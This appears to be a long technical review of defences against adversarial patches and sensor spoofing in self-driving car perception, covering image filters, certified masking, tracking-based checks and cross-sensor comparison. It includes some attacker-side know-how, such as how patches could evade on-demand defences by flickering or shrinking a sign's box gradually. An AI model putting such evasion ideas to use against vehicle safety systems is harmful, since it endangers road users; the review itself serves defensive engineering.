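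Zheng and colleagues ran 11 defences on 94,000 images with 94 types of patch, mostly to test whether detectors could still find people. Without a defence, average precision for people was 0.307. Gradient smoothing raised it to 0.716, Segment-and-Complete to 0.609, Jedi to 0.589 and a diffusion-based filter to 0.562. NutNet, which looks for regions that differ from the clean images it has learned, raised it the most, to 0.765. It was also among the faster defences, so it is reasonable to test it on road signs, though adaptive attacks weakened it too.

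Retraining can repair some of the gaps. After Zheng and colleagues retrained Segment-and-Complete on their larger collection of patches, average precision against one clothing pattern absent from that collection rose from 0.042 to 0.713. A manufacturer could try the same with stop-sign designs. Retraining happens before the car ships, so it would not slow the filter.

Some filters can remove the object they should protect. PAD did well on digital images, but in tests with printed patches it tended to mistake people for patches. It also took about 30 seconds per image, far longer than the 11 ms in the Lancaster ratings. Even the ranking of filters by speed varies between studies. Segment-and-Complete was the fastest of the nine filters that Zheng and colleagues timed, but it took five times as long as gradient smoothing on the computer Wu and colleagues used.

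### Smoothing and noise in driving simulators

Sun and colleagues tested gradient smoothing in closed-loop simulations with an end-to-end driving model. A screen on the back of the car ahead showed patterns designed to steer the victim car onto another route. The attack brought the victim to the attacker's chosen destination on 13 of 14 routes without smoothing and on nine with it.

The filter gave less protection than the five failed attacks suggest. One of them had also failed without the filter. In the other four, the victim followed 98% to 99% of the attacker's route before drifting off it. After filtering, the brightness changes in the patch were still 10.3 times as strong as those in its surroundings. The filter took 10.7 ms per frame.

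The filter's settings may explain why so much of the patch survived. Sun and colleagues used a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, and set its width to 0.2. If that means 0.2 pixels, as is usual, the nearest neighbours get about four millionths of the central pixel's weight, so the blur changes almost nothing. The drop from 13 routes to nine could then be due to chance. A stronger blur might remove more of the patch, but it would also remove more detail from the image of the road.

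*Securing the Lane* (2025), from Graz University of Technology, compares Gaussian blur, Gaussian noise and adversarial training on four lane-detection networks in the MetaDrive simulator. Noise and adversarial training significantly reduced attack success without harming accuracy, while blur did worse than expected. Lane markings are thin lines, so blur may weaken the edges that the networks need. Adding noise requires little more than one random number per colour value, so few defences need less compute.

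The ranking may not hold for marks on a real road. In an earlier study from the same university, Blazevic, Toch and Basic (2024) attacked the same four networks by altering image data that the system had already pre-processed. Someone with paint or a sticker can't alter that data directly. If the later comparison used the same kind of attack, an engineer would need to repeat the comparison with printed patterns in front of a camera.

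### PatchBlock: moving the filter to the CPU

Filters that use neural networks compete with the detector for the GPU. *PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that runs entirely on the CPU and needs no training on patches.

PatchBlock moves a window about 50 pixels wide across the image and cuts out overlapping or adjacent chunks. It then calculates the mutual information between each chunk and its neighbours, a measure of how much the pixel values in one reveal about those in the other:

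I(P; N) = Σ p(a, b) · log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

In this formula, a is a pixel value in the chunk P and b is one in its neighbours N. The term p(a, b) is how often the two values occur together, while p(a) and p(b) are how often each occurs overall. Suppose pixels can only be dark or bright, each half of the time. The mutual information is 1 bit if paired pixels from P and N always match, and zero if all four combinations of dark and bright are equally common. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that chunks containing an adversarial patch have unusually high mutual information with their neighbours.

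Comparing every chunk with the whole image took about 250 ms on a laptop. Using only the neighbouring chunks cut this to 60 ms.

An isolation forest, a set of decision trees that repeatedly split the chunks into two groups, then picks out the unusual chunks. These end up alone after far fewer splits than ordinary ones. Standard trees split at random values, but PatchBlock looks for values that leave the two groups' averages far apart and the spread within each group small, which isolates outliers sooner. It marks about 1% of the chunks as suspicious.

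PatchBlock simplifies the marked chunks by singular value decomposition, which writes a chunk's pixel values M as a sum of simple patterns:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each pair of vectors u and v describes one pattern across the chunk's rows and columns, and the singular value σ gives the pattern's strength. The patterns are ordered from strongest to weakest. If the singular values are 60, 25, 10 and 5, keeping 85% of their total means keeping only the first two patterns. Keeping 85% to 90% gave the best results in the team's tests. This preserves the broad shading of a real object that PatchBlock has marked by mistake, but it might also preserve an attack that relies on broad shapes.

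#### Accuracy

On ImageNet photographs, a well-known adversarial patch reduced the accuracy of three classifiers to between 0% and 3%. PatchBlock, running on a laptop, raised accuracy to 62% for VGG-19 (75% on clean images), 69% for ResNet-50 (79%) and 78% for a vision transformer (84%). Results on two Jetson computers were similar. Against the same patch, ResNet-50 reached only 54% with gradient smoothing, but it reached 66% with an earlier method that used dimensionality reduction. That is close to PatchBlock's 69%, so PatchBlock's other steps may add little accuracy.

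In tests with a patch that hides people from the YOLOv4 detector, PatchBlock also raised average precision from 14.28% to 92.86% on one dataset and from 17.07% to 100% on another. The first two figures are about 2/14 and 13/14, and 17.07% is about 7/41, so these tests may have used very few images.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues say that PatchBlock reduces accuracy on clean images only slightly, but their tables list that accuracy only for the unfiltered models. The algorithm marks a fixed share of chunks in every image, so it alters clean images too. A distant stop sign is smaller than one 50-pixel chunk, and simplifying that chunk could blur the whole sign. The team acknowledges that an adaptive attacker might reduce the protection, but reports no test of an attack designed to keep mutual information low.

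#### Speed

| Device | PatchBlock on a 224-pixel image | ResNet-50 classifier alone | PatchBlock on a 416-pixel image (person detection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop with 8-core CPU | 74 ms | 18 ms | 326 ms |
| Jetson Orin, 12-core CPU | 204 ms | 61 ms | 782 ms |
| Jetson Orin Nano, 6-core CPU | 318 ms | 72 ms | 1,384 ms |

In the team's comparison, PatchBlock took 317 ms per image, while Jedi took 1,133 ms and used three times as much energy. Both are too slow to filter every frame in a moving car. On the Orin, PatchBlock takes 782 ms to prepare one detection image before the detector can start, and a car at 40 km/h travels 8.7 m in that time.

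Splitting the work between two processors does not remove this delay. The CPU can filter the next image while the GPU classifies the current one, so filtering takes no GPU time. But the CPU is the slower stage, so PatchBlock filters images in batches of two to four to keep the GPU busy. Batching can increase the number of images processed per second, but it does not make any single result arrive sooner. In a car, the CPU may also have to run the planner and tracker. PatchBlock is better suited to a fixed surveillance camera, or to a car that only occasionally checks a stored image.

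### Masks that come with a guarantee

Certified masking works without recognising the patch. PatchCleanser uses a set of masks, at least one of which completely covers the patch wherever the attacker puts it.

Take a strip of a stop sign 13 pixels wide and a patch 2 pixels wide. Mask A covers pixels 1 to 5, mask B covers 5 to 9 and mask C covers 9 to 13. Any two neighbouring pixels lie inside at least one mask. In general, masks spaced s pixels apart need a width of

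m = p + s − 1

to cover every patch of width p. Here p is 2 and s is 4, so m is 5.

Before any attack, the tester runs the classifier on the clean strip under each mask and each pair of masks, six versions in all. If the classifier outputs "stop" every time, the strip is certified. Suppose an attacker then puts a patch on pixels 6 and 7. Mask B covers the patch, leaving the same masked strip as before the attack, so the classifier still outputs "stop", whatever the patch looks like. Under masks A and C the patch is visible, and the classifier may output "yield" for both.

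A majority vote would give the wrong answer, so PatchCleanser adds a second mask to each version that disagrees with the majority, and accepts that version's answer if it stays the same under every second mask. "Stop" passes because mask B already hides the patch, and every pair that includes B gave "stop" on the clean strip. A minority answer of "yield" would fail because adding mask B would change it to "stop". If no minority answer passes, the version under mask B must be in the majority, so the majority answer is right.

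#### Certified accuracy on traffic signs

In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied PatchCleanser to 2,000 images of German traffic signs. They assumed one square patch covering 2.4% of the image and used 36 masks. Certifying an image takes 666 runs of the classifier, one for each mask and one for each pair of masks.

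With an ordinary ResNet-50, PatchCleanser could certify only 4.8% of the images. A single mask could hide the digits that distinguish a 30 sign from an 80, and none of the 651 speed-limit images tested on a smaller network could be certified. Under real digital patches, PatchCleanser lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.6% to 74.6%.

Training the classifier on signs covered by random pairs of the same masks, often over the centre, then raised certified accuracy to 60.0% and accuracy under digital patches to 85.7%. The patches targeted the undefended model, so the 85.7% could fall under an adaptive attack, but the 60.0% holds for any patch within the assumed size. On clean images, the defended classifier was 93.7% accurate, compared with 99.2% for an undefended one. This loss is substantial because the system will rarely or never encounter a patch.

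The defence also takes longest when an attack is under way. PatchCleanser stops if all 36 masked versions of the image get the same label. If four get a different label, the second round can add almost 140 more runs. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to images with several labels, treats the number of masks as a computing budget, because each extra mask adds checks.

#### ObjectSeeker and PatchCURE

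ObjectSeeker applies masking to object detection. It masks the image on one side of each of a set of horizontal and vertical lines in turn, runs the detector on every version and merges the boxes. These repeated runs explain its running time of 96.6λ. When Zheng and colleagues tested it with 30 lines in each direction, it raised YOLOv3's average precision for people with one patch from 0.322 to 0.692. NutNet, which has no guarantee, reached 0.874.

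In tests by Wu and colleagues, ObjectSeeker gave patched cars and stop signs little protection. A mask that hides a patch in the middle of a sign also hides much of the sign, leaving the detector too little to recognise. The guarantee covers only objects that the detector can still find with the masks in place, so a certified defence can leave many objects unprotected.

According to Saxena and colleagues, later designs such as PatchCURE are more efficient than PatchCleanser. But Chan (2026) points out in *MRCert* that existing masking defences, however fast, issue their certificates for clean test images whose correct labels are known. An image from a car's camera may already contain a patch, and these defences cannot confirm that the label they return for it is right. Chan's method can confirm the label for 35.1% of patched ImageNet images with a patch 16 pixels wide, while PatchCURE failed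 completely on this test.

#### What the guarantee leaves out on a road

The limit on patch size is easy to exceed. In the traffic-sign tests, the patch could be up to 5/32 of the image's width. If a stop sign 75 cm wide fills the image, the guarantee covers one sticker up to about 12 cm square. It does not cover a larger sticker, two small ones far apart, or a pattern projected across the whole sign. Covering two patches requires many more combinations of masks, and Zheng and colleagues warn that the computation ObjectSeeker needs grows exponentially with the number of patches.

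A certified sign classifier also depends on a detector to find the sign first. If a patch hides the sign from the detector, the classifier never receives an image of it. The 60.0% is the classifier's result on cropped photographs of signs, not the share of stop signs at which the car is sure to stop. The guarantee also doesn't cover fog or glare, which change pixels all over the image.

### When a filter is worth running

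A filter can cause the detector to miss objects in any clean image, but it helps only when an image has been attacked. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the undefended detector found 515 of every 1,000 real objects in clean images, and gradient smoothing reduced this to 436. Against the RP2 attack, smoothing helped the detector find about 211 more of every 1,000 patched stop signs. If all missed objects matter equally, more than 27% of signs would need to carry such a patch for smoothing to find more objects than it loses. This threshold is rough because the two figures come from different sets of objects, but no public road comes close to it.

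Segment-and-Complete lost only two of every 1,000 clean objects and saved 463 of every 1,000 people with the square patch. By the same calculation, it would save more than it lost if just 0.4% of people wore the patch. It saved none against the stop-sign patches. To protect stop signs, an engineer would have to retrain it and then test it with new patches designed to defeat the retrained version.

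Running the detector on both the original and the filtered image avoids most of the lost detections. With gradient smoothing, this takes about 2.1λ, or 31 ms on the Xavier, and keeps every object found in the original. It also keeps the false boxes from both images, so the engineer must check whether the car brakes more often for objects that aren't there. A difference between the two results can signal a possible attack.

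For a camera-based Level 2 car, none of these filters has yet shown enough benefit to justify replacing every frame with a filtered one. Retrained versions of Segment-and-Complete or NutNet are the most promising for the front camera, provided they still work against adaptive attacks and meet the deadline on the production computer. A slower filter is easier to justify if it runs only when something looks wrong, such as a stop sign vanishing as the car approaches it.

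## Tracking objects over time and activating heavier defences on demand

A filter that works on one frame at a time can't check whether objects move continuously, as real ones do. A stop sign 20 m ahead, for example, can't disappear a twentieth of a second later unless something has blocked the view. Attackers find this continuity hard to fake because a printed patch rarely works at every distance. When Wu and colleagues moved a camera towards a stop sign with a SysAdv patch, the patch had no effect between 20 and 12 m. The undefended detector then missed the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 m, all frames between 8 and 4 m, and 46% of frames within 4 m.

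Using this evidence takes little computation because the tracker already stores each object's position and size. A movement check needs only a few numbers per object, while an image filter must process about 400,000 pixels.

### Predicting the next frame

For each object, a Kalman filter stores the box's position and size, how fast each is changing, and how uncertain each estimate is. The predict step moves the estimates forward by one frame. The update step corrects them with the new detection. For the width of a box, the calculation is:

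predict: w′ = w + g

update: w = w′ + K · (z − w′), with K = P / (P + R)

Here w is the estimated width, g its growth per frame, w′ the predicted width and z the width the detector measures. P and R are the variances (squared uncertainties) of the prediction and the detector's measurement, respectively. The gain K sets how far the new detection moves the estimate.

Suppose a stop sign's box is 40 pixels wide and growing by 2 pixels a frame, so the predicted width is 42. P is 6, made up of 4 from the last estimate, 1 from the growth rate and 1 for unpredictable changes. R is 4, so K is 0.6. If the detector reports 45 pixels, the new estimate is 42 + 0.6 × 3 = 43.8. The filter also uses a smaller gain of 0.1 to correct the growth rate from 2 to 2.3 pixels a frame.

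If the detector then misses the sign, the filter skips the update and keeps predicting. Over three missed frames, it predicts widths of 46.1, 48.4 and 50.7 pixels, while the standard deviation rises from about 1.5 pixels to 4. A defence can use the sign's predicted position and size in the image to search for it.

*Weighted Average Precision* (2020) proposes raising an alarm only after the detector has missed an object enough times for the tracker to delete it, on the grounds that a shorter attack does not affect the tracker's output. This avoids many false alarms, but the alarm comes only when the tracker is about to lose the object.

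### Does it move like a person?

*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) introduces PercepGuard, which uses tracks to find objects with the wrong label. A small recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, predicts an object's class from its boxes alone. A pedestrian's box is usually tall and narrow and drifts towards the edge of the image as the car passes. The box around a car ahead is wider and tends to stay near the centre. If the network's prediction differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

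The network has 50 memory units and takes four numbers per frame, which gives its main layer about 11,000 weights. That is a tiny fraction of the number in the detector, so the extra computation should be very small even with dozens of objects in view.

Man and colleagues say five frames, or 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second, are enough for a decision. But their training and test videos ran at five frames a second, so five frames covered about a second of movement. At 30 frames a second, an object moves much less in five frames, so the network may need more of them. A manufacturer should retrain and test the network at the car's own frame rate.

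In the main tests, patches made a detector label cars as people. PercepGuard caught nearly all the attacks designed without knowledge of it, but fewer of the adaptive ones, which also changed the shape of the bounding box. Adding the car's own speed and the object's relative speed makes such attacks harder, because a "person" who stays just ahead of a car at 40 mph is implausible. Later studies by other teams gave very different results. *PhySense* (Yu, Li et al., 2024) retested PercepGuard against several physical attacks. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) tested it against an attack that shifts bounding boxes slightly to mislead predictions of a vehicle's path. *FlyTrap* (2025) tested it on systems that follow a target by camera.

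| Test of PercepGuard | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Man and colleagues, real videos, ordinary attacks | 99.6–100% | 5% |
| Same videos, adaptive attacks | 86–99%, lowest for the largest patch | 5% |
| Simulated videos with speed data, adaptive attacks | 99% | 8% |
| Road tests with a monitor or projector | 43 of 45 | Not given |
| Yu and colleagues | 96% | 23% |
| *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* | 4 of 400 | Not given |
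| *FlyTrap*, one version of the attack | 2.8% | Not given |

The two very low rates come from attacks that PercepGuard isn't designed to detect. If an attacker shifts a car's box slightly without changing the label "car", the label and the movement still agree. On the misclassification attacks that PercepGuard targets, *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) reports an F1 score of 0.781 over 147 sequences. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks detected, so this is weaker than the original result.

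False alarms are the bigger obstacle in a car. If each of 20 objects in view has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. Yu and colleagues attribute part of their much higher false-alarm rate to a bias towards the vehicle class. They also found that when the detector missed some frames, objects seemed to jump, and PercepGuard mistook cyclists for vehicles. An alarm shouldn't trigger braking by itself. Man and colleagues recommend sending the planner a warning and leaving the object in place.

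The gain from speed data is also less certain than it looks in the table, because the tests with and without it used different videos. Speed data did not help at walking pace. Both misses in the road tests happened when the vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a plausible speed for a pedestrian.

### Adding size, texture and behaviour

Besides checking the path of the box, PhySense estimates each object's size and position in three dimensions, samples its surface texture and classifies its behaviour, such as turning or changing lanes. It also looks for interactions, such as one vehicle slowing for another. It connects interacting objects in a graph and chooses the set of labels that best fits all the evidence. If a patch causes a car to be misclassified as a pedestrian, the car's length, its metallic surface and the traffic following it all favour the label "car". PhySense can therefore suggest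 the right label as well as raise an alarm.

Yu and colleagues tested PhySense on two public driving datasets and one simulated dataset. They report that it detected more than 99% of misclassified objects and corrected at least 98%. The false alarm rate was about 5% on two of the datasets and zero on the third. Many errors were confusions between cars and trucks, which rarely affect planning, so treating both as one class would remove some false alarms.

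PhySense took 37 ms on average on a server with an RTX 4090 graphics card and a fast desktop processor. Its steps had taken about 70 ms when run one after another, including 36.5 ms for texture analysis. The total could easily exceed a 50 ms budget on a car's computer. An engineer could save time by sampling less texture. Correction accuracy fell only from 98.3% to 95.2% when PhySense sampled one region per object instead of eight. Removing size, the most useful evidence, cut accuracy to 70.2%.

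The team also drove a Tesla Model 3 for 8.6 hours, with test patterns on other vehicles, and ran PhySense on the car's camera recordings. Accuracy was slightly lower than on the datasets because other road users sometimes blocked the view. The detector under attack was YOLOv3, so these tests don't show how Tesla's own software would respond. When attackers knew about PhySense, 12% of the patterns from their best strategy got past it at least once. The team accepts that an attacker with more time and computing power could do better.

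*VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) checks an object's component parts instead. It reports that an adaptive attacker needs changes 30 times as strong as those in earlier attacks on trackers. VOGUES uses a second network to estimate a person's pose, which adds computation. For end-to-end models, *AD²* (2026) trains a classifier on images from three overlapping cameras at two successive time steps.

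### AdROD's random detectors

PercepGuard and PhySense need a detected object to check, so they can't help when a patch hides a stop sign completely. AdROD tries to find the hidden sign with detectors that did not exist when the attacker designed the patch. For each new detector, its hypernetwork turns a list of random numbers into small changes to the original weights:

Θ′ = Θ + BA

Θ is the original table of weights in one layer, and B and A are two much smaller tables. If Θ has 256 rows and 256 columns, it holds 65,536 weights. B has 256 rows and 4 columns, and A has 4 rows and 256 columns, so the hypernetwork generates only 2,048 numbers. The 4 is the rank of the change. Wu and colleagues found that a rank of 1 badly reduced accuracy, a rank of 64 made training unstable, and higher ranks gave less protection.

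Training rewards the generated detectors for finding objects and penalises them for having similar weights. It uses only clean images and took about 10 hours on one graphics card, so repeating it for every software update should be practical.

AdROD also uses the same random numbers to shuffle the image. It divides the image into blocks of 4 × 4 pixels and rearranges the pixels within each block, using the same order for every block but a different order for each colour channel. Each generated detector learns to work with its own shuffle. The shuffle breaks up the fine pattern of a patch but leaves the outline of a large sign mostly intact.

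The table shows how much each part contributes against the SysAdv patch on stop signs. The last three rows show results from pooling the detections of ten generated detectors.

| Version | Attack success rate per frame | Clean mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended detector | 0.728 | 0.562 |
| Undefended detector on shuffled images | 0.834 | 0.132 |
| Random weights only | 0.613 | 0.544 |
| Matching shuffles only | 0.498 | 0.476 |
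| Random weights and matching shuffles | 0.195 | 0.424 |

Shuffling the image without retraining the detector worsens the results. The two parts together give far more protection than either alone, but clean accuracy falls to 0.424, partly because pooling ten detectors also pools their false boxes.

#### Using disagreement to remove false boxes

AdROD's continuous mode separates patched signs from false boxes by how much the detectors' scores vary, because raising the confidence threshold would remove both. Suppose five detectors give a patched sign objectness scores (how likely the box is to contain any object) of 0.8, 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.7. The patch fools some detectors but not others, so the variance is 0.078. A false box around a red awning might get 0.35, 0.40, 0.38, 0.36 and 0.41, with a variance of 0.0005.

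The continuous mode keeps every box with a confidence of at least 0.5. It keeps a weaker box only if it is among the ten with the most disagreement. It then merges these boxes with the original detector's output, which recovers objects that the shuffling made harder to find. Clean mAP rises to 0.541, and the attack success rate stays at 0.195.

Wu and colleagues tested AdROD's continuous mode on the same ten digital patches they used to test filters. It cut the average attack success rate to 0.18, compared with 0.48 for the best filters. Adversarial training on stop signs gave a slightly lower rate for stop signs (0.16, against 0.19 for AdROD) but a much higher one for people (0.66 against 0.13). AdROD's main advantage is therefore that it doesn't require guessing which objects an attacker will choose.

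### Waiting for an object to vanish

AdROD's on-demand mode runs the original detector and a Kalman filter until a tracked object disappears abruptly. An object that drives away usually shrinks first, and one that passes behind a lorry disappears gradually. If an object's box vanishes without the shrinking that the filter would predict, AdROD puts the object on a watch list and keeps predicting its position. If the detector finds the object again within three frames, AdROD treats the loss as an ordinary error.

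After three misses in a row, AdROD generates a detector and runs it on the current image. It accepts a box only if the box matches the predicted position of a watched object. It runs further detectors, up to the maximum of ten, only while a watched object is still missing. If the search keeps failing over many frames, AdROD issues a warning and switches the ensemble off. The warning may mean that an attack has succeeded or that the missing object was never real.

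Waiting for three frames is a compromise. In the outdoor test, the attack success rate was 0.033 with a one-frame wait, 0.058 with three frames and 0.079 with five. With a one-frame wait, however, the ensemble activated almost every time an ordinary error made the detector briefly lose an object.

### Two outdoor tests

The first test was the 20 m approach to a patched stop sign on a private road. The second was a vehicle security challenge run by a third party, with a different camera and a car travelling at 20 km/h. For this test, Wu and colleagues made one patch for low-resolution images and another for high-resolution images. The figures are attack success rates per frame.

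| Test | Undefended | Continuous | On demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private road | 0 to 1.00, depending on distance | 0.025 | 0.058 |
| Third party, low-resolution patch | 0.719 | 0.219 | 0.344 |
| Third party, high-resolution patch | 0.759 | 0.310 | 0.345 |

The wide-angle camera is a likely cause of the weaker third-party result, though the team doesn't give one. It made the sign smaller in the image, and shuffling damages a small sign more. A sign 100 pixels wide spans 25 blocks and keeps its shape, but one 20 pixels wide spans only five and may lose much of its lettering along with the patch. The undefended detector may also have sometimes missed such a small sign even without a patch, but the team gives no figure for a clean sign in this test.

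The three-frame wait probably explains part of the gap between the two modes, but it can't explain why the continuous mode, which doesn't wait, missed 22% to 31% of frames.

The third-party test also seems to have been very short. The rates match counts out of 32 frames for the low-resolution patch and 29 for the high-resolution one, or about three seconds of video each at ten frames a second. The modes would then differ by four frames for one patch and by a single frame for the other. The test supports the claim that AdROD helps with an unfamiliar camera, but a longer test could give considerably different rates.

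A weakness of the private-road result is that the undefended detector found the sign throughout the first 8 m of the approach. A car that keeps detected signs in memory, as three of the four production cars in the earlier tests did, would probably have registered it before the patch took effect. Recovering a lost object should matter more for pedestrians and vehicles, because planning depends on their current positions, but this is untested because all the on-demand results are for stop signs.

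AdROD also worked with a second type of detector, Faster R-CNN. On the private-road images, four generated detectors in on-demand mode cut the attack success rate from 0.635 to 0.071, so the defence may still be useful in cars that lack the computing capacity for ten detectors.

### Attackers who know about AdROD

Wu and colleagues tested adaptive attacks only on the continuous mode. The attacker knew everything except the random numbers in use at the time, and could generate similar detectors and design a patch against them. The best such patch succeeded in 25.7% of frames, compared with 19.5% for a patch designed on the ordinary detector. The attack was weaker with an added term that made the generated detectors agree with each other so that the hidden sign would not stand out.

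This is good evidence, but stronger attacks may have been possible. A patch designed against ten generated detectors should cope better with AdROD's random choices than one designed against two. Yet the patches designed against ten did worse, even against the undefended detector, where success fell from about 62% to 22% for an attacker with the hypernetwork. The team says it is harder to find one patch that works on all ten. If so, an attacker with a better search method or more computing time might succeed more often.

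The on-demand mode gives an attacker other options. A patch could shrink the sign's box gradually before hiding it, so that the loss looks natural. It could also let the detector find the sign only in every third frame. Two misses in a row don't activate the ensemble, and the simulated car needs two of its three detections to come from consecutive frames, so it would never stop. Controlling a printed patch that precisely would be difficult, but similar flicker could occur by chance. Dropping the requirement for consecutive frames would let the car stop in such cases, at the risk of more false stops.

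### What three frames cost

In the simulator, a car approached a stop sign at 20 to 40 km/h, with perception and control running 20 times a second. The car always stopped safely if the sign had no patch. When the sign was patched, the undefended car missed more stops as its speed rose, but neither mode of AdROD missed any at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, the continuous mode still missed none, but the on-demand mode occasionally missed one because the sign was in view for too few frames to establish a track.

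Up to 35 km/h, the on-demand mode stopped the car slightly further from the line than the continuous mode did. Once active, it searches for one particular sign and finds it consistently, while the continuous mode may have to wait until its detectors' outputs differ enough. At 40 km/h, the delay before activation outweighs this advantage.

A car at 40 km/h travels 1.7 m in the 150 ms that three frames take at 20 Hz, and 6.7 m in the 600 ms they take at 5 Hz. The active ensemble then needs another 76 ms on average on the Xavier, which brings the 5 Hz total to 7.5 m, almost as much as the 8.5 m the car needs to brake on dry asphalt. This delay helps explain why the on-demand mode missed more stops at 40 km/h when perception ran slowly.

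An engineer can reduce the delay by setting the wait in milliseconds. With a limit of 150 ms, AdROD would wait for three frames at 20 Hz but only one at 5 Hz. It would then have more false activations at 5 Hz, when the computer has little spare processing time, so the engineer would also need to cap the number of detectors. Neither mode has simulator results above 40 km/h, where the car travels farther during the wait and has less room for error.

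### Objects without a track, and objects that don't exist

The on-demand mode can recover only an object that the detector has found at least once. If a patch is already hiding a sign when it comes into view around a bend, there is no track to lose, so nothing triggers the ensemble. Wu and colleagues suggest running the ensemble periodically as a fallback. A full run takes 196 ms, so one run a second would use about a fifth of the Xavier's time for a single camera, and a car at 40 km/h would travel 11 m between runs. A periodic check would also need the continuous mode's disagreement test, because there would be no predicted position to match.

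AdROD does not cover invented objects either, but motion checks can find some of them. In the PercepGuard road tests, a stop sign shown on a monitor moved along with the truck carrying it, which a real stop sign would not do. For lidar, *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) compares each detected car's position with the position earlier scans suggest. It identified fake cars with a 98% success rate while processing 41 scans a second, but the team had not yet tested it against an attacker who keeps the fake car in place over several scans. A fake sign on a real pole is even harder to detect, because it moves through the camera image exactly as a genuine one would.

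## Checking cameras against other sensors and maps

A map that shows no stop sign at a junction can expose a fake one on a real pole, which tracking can't do. Detecting other errors requires a second kind of sensor. If someone projects a picture of a pedestrian onto the road, the camera may detect a person where lidar measures flat asphalt.

Each source has its own weaknesses. According to *Security in Collaborative Driving* (2026), cameras provide rich visual detail but do worse in poor light, lidar measures distance accurately in any light, and radar works well in bad weather. Heavy rain, fog and snow disrupt lidar. Kim and Kaur also note that lidar records empty space when a pulse doesn't return, even if a dark or transparent object caused the loss. A missing lidar detection is therefore weaker evidence of empty space than a detection is of an object.

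### A pedestrian the camera misses

Suppose a car is driving at 40 km/h towards a pedestrian whose clothing hides them from the camera's detector. The lidar finds a person-sized cluster of points 20 m ahead and 2 m to the right. Before comparing the two sensors' outputs, the software has to work out where the cluster should appear in the camera image.

It first aligns the times. If the lidar measured the cluster 40 ms before the camera took its image, the car has since moved 0.44 m, so the pedestrian is now 19.56 m ahead. The correction is small here, but two cars driving towards each other, each at 130 km/h, get almost 3 m closer in the same 40 ms.

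The software then converts the position into pixels:

u = f · X / Z

Here X is the distance to the side, Z the distance ahead, f the camera's focal length in pixels and u the horizontal distance from the image centre. With f = 1,000, the pedestrian should appear 102 pixels right of centre, in a box about 26 pixels wide and 87 tall. This step depends on knowing exactly how the sensors are angled relative to each other, because an error of 1° shifts the expected box by 17 pixels. Its IoU with a correct camera box would then be about 0.2, and a system that requires 0.5 for a match would treat one pedestrian as two unrelated objects.

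Next, the software looks for a camera detection that overlaps the expected box, and in this case finds none. That counts as a disagreement only if the pedestrian was visible to the camera. A lidar on the roof may detect a pedestrian over a parked car that blocks the camera's view.

One way to weigh the disagreement is to multiply the odds that a person is there by a ratio for each sensor:

new odds = old odds × P(reading if a person is there) / P(reading if nobody is there)

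Suppose the odds that a person is there start at 1 to 99. The lidar reports such a cluster 90% of the time when a person is there and 1% of the time when nobody is. The camera reports nothing 98% of the time when nobody is there. When somebody is there, it misses them 5% of the time in good light but 60% in glare. A radar detects 70% of people and reports a false object in 5% of cases.

| Evidence | Chance of a person, good light | Chance of a person, glare |
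|---|---|---|
| Lidar sees a person, camera doesn't | 4% | 36% |
| Radar also detects something | 39% | 89% |

A camera result is much weaker evidence in glare, so the weight given to each sensor should change with the conditions. Even a 4% chance that a person is ahead justifies slowing down, since hitting a person is far worse than braking for nothing. The car can therefore react before it knows which sensor is wrong.

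An attacker can exploit this calculation because its 5% miss rate comes from tests on ordinary pedestrians. The clothing pattern might make the camera miss the wearer in 90% of images. With that miss rate, the chance that a person is present, given the lidar reading, would be 46% instead of 4%. Fixed weights based on clean data give a camera the most influence in good light, when it also captures a printed pattern most clearly.

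#### Finding the faulty sensor

When only two sensors are compared and they disagree, the software can't determine which one is wrong. A third sensor allows it to compare them in pairs. If lidar and radar agree with each other but not with the camera, the camera is probably wrong, unless a single attack or fault affected both lidar and radar.

*Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) applies this idea to depth. In one experiment, it compares depth estimates from three cameras in recorded driving data. The estimates differed by less than 10% in virtually all normal cases and by more than 12.5% in 99% of attacks. Rain on one lens or a slightly loose mount could close the narrow gap between those figures, so a manufacturer would need to set the threshold with data from old and dirty cars as well as new ones.

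The comparison takes little computing. Most of the computing usually goes to a second neural network that detects objects in the lidar data. Checking whether something solid is in the car's path, without classifying it, takes less. A lidar with 0.47° between its beams puts about 30 points on a pedestrian at 20 m, which is plenty for this check, but only about five at 50 m.

### Why one fused network is not a second opinion

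Many systems combine data from different sensors inside one network. Each sensor has its own first layers, which turn its data into features (lists of numbers that describe the scene). Later layers blend the features and output a single list of objects. This usually improves accuracy in normal driving, because the network can use both the camera's detail and the lidar's distances.

But the blended output no longer shows what each sensor found. As a much simplified example, suppose the network gives the camera a weight of 0.7 and the lidar 0.3. For the hidden pedestrian, the camera's evidence is 0.05 and the lidar's is 0.90, so the combined score is 0.305. With a threshold of 0.4, the network misses the pedestrian despite the lidar's strong evidence. A real network's weights are more complicated and can change with the scene, but nothing in ordinary training forces it to keep an object that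 only one sensor detects.

*Blinded by the Beam* (Solanki, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a real-time defence against lasers that create misleading patterns in camera images. It is designed for laser attacks, so it can't replace comparing the camera with other sensors.

For an independent check, the manufacturer has to keep at least one path from the lidar or radar to the planner that bypasses the fused network, such as the solid-object check. A separate output that reads the network's blended features isn't independent, because an attack that corrupts those features corrupts both outputs.

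### Attacks on camera and lidar together

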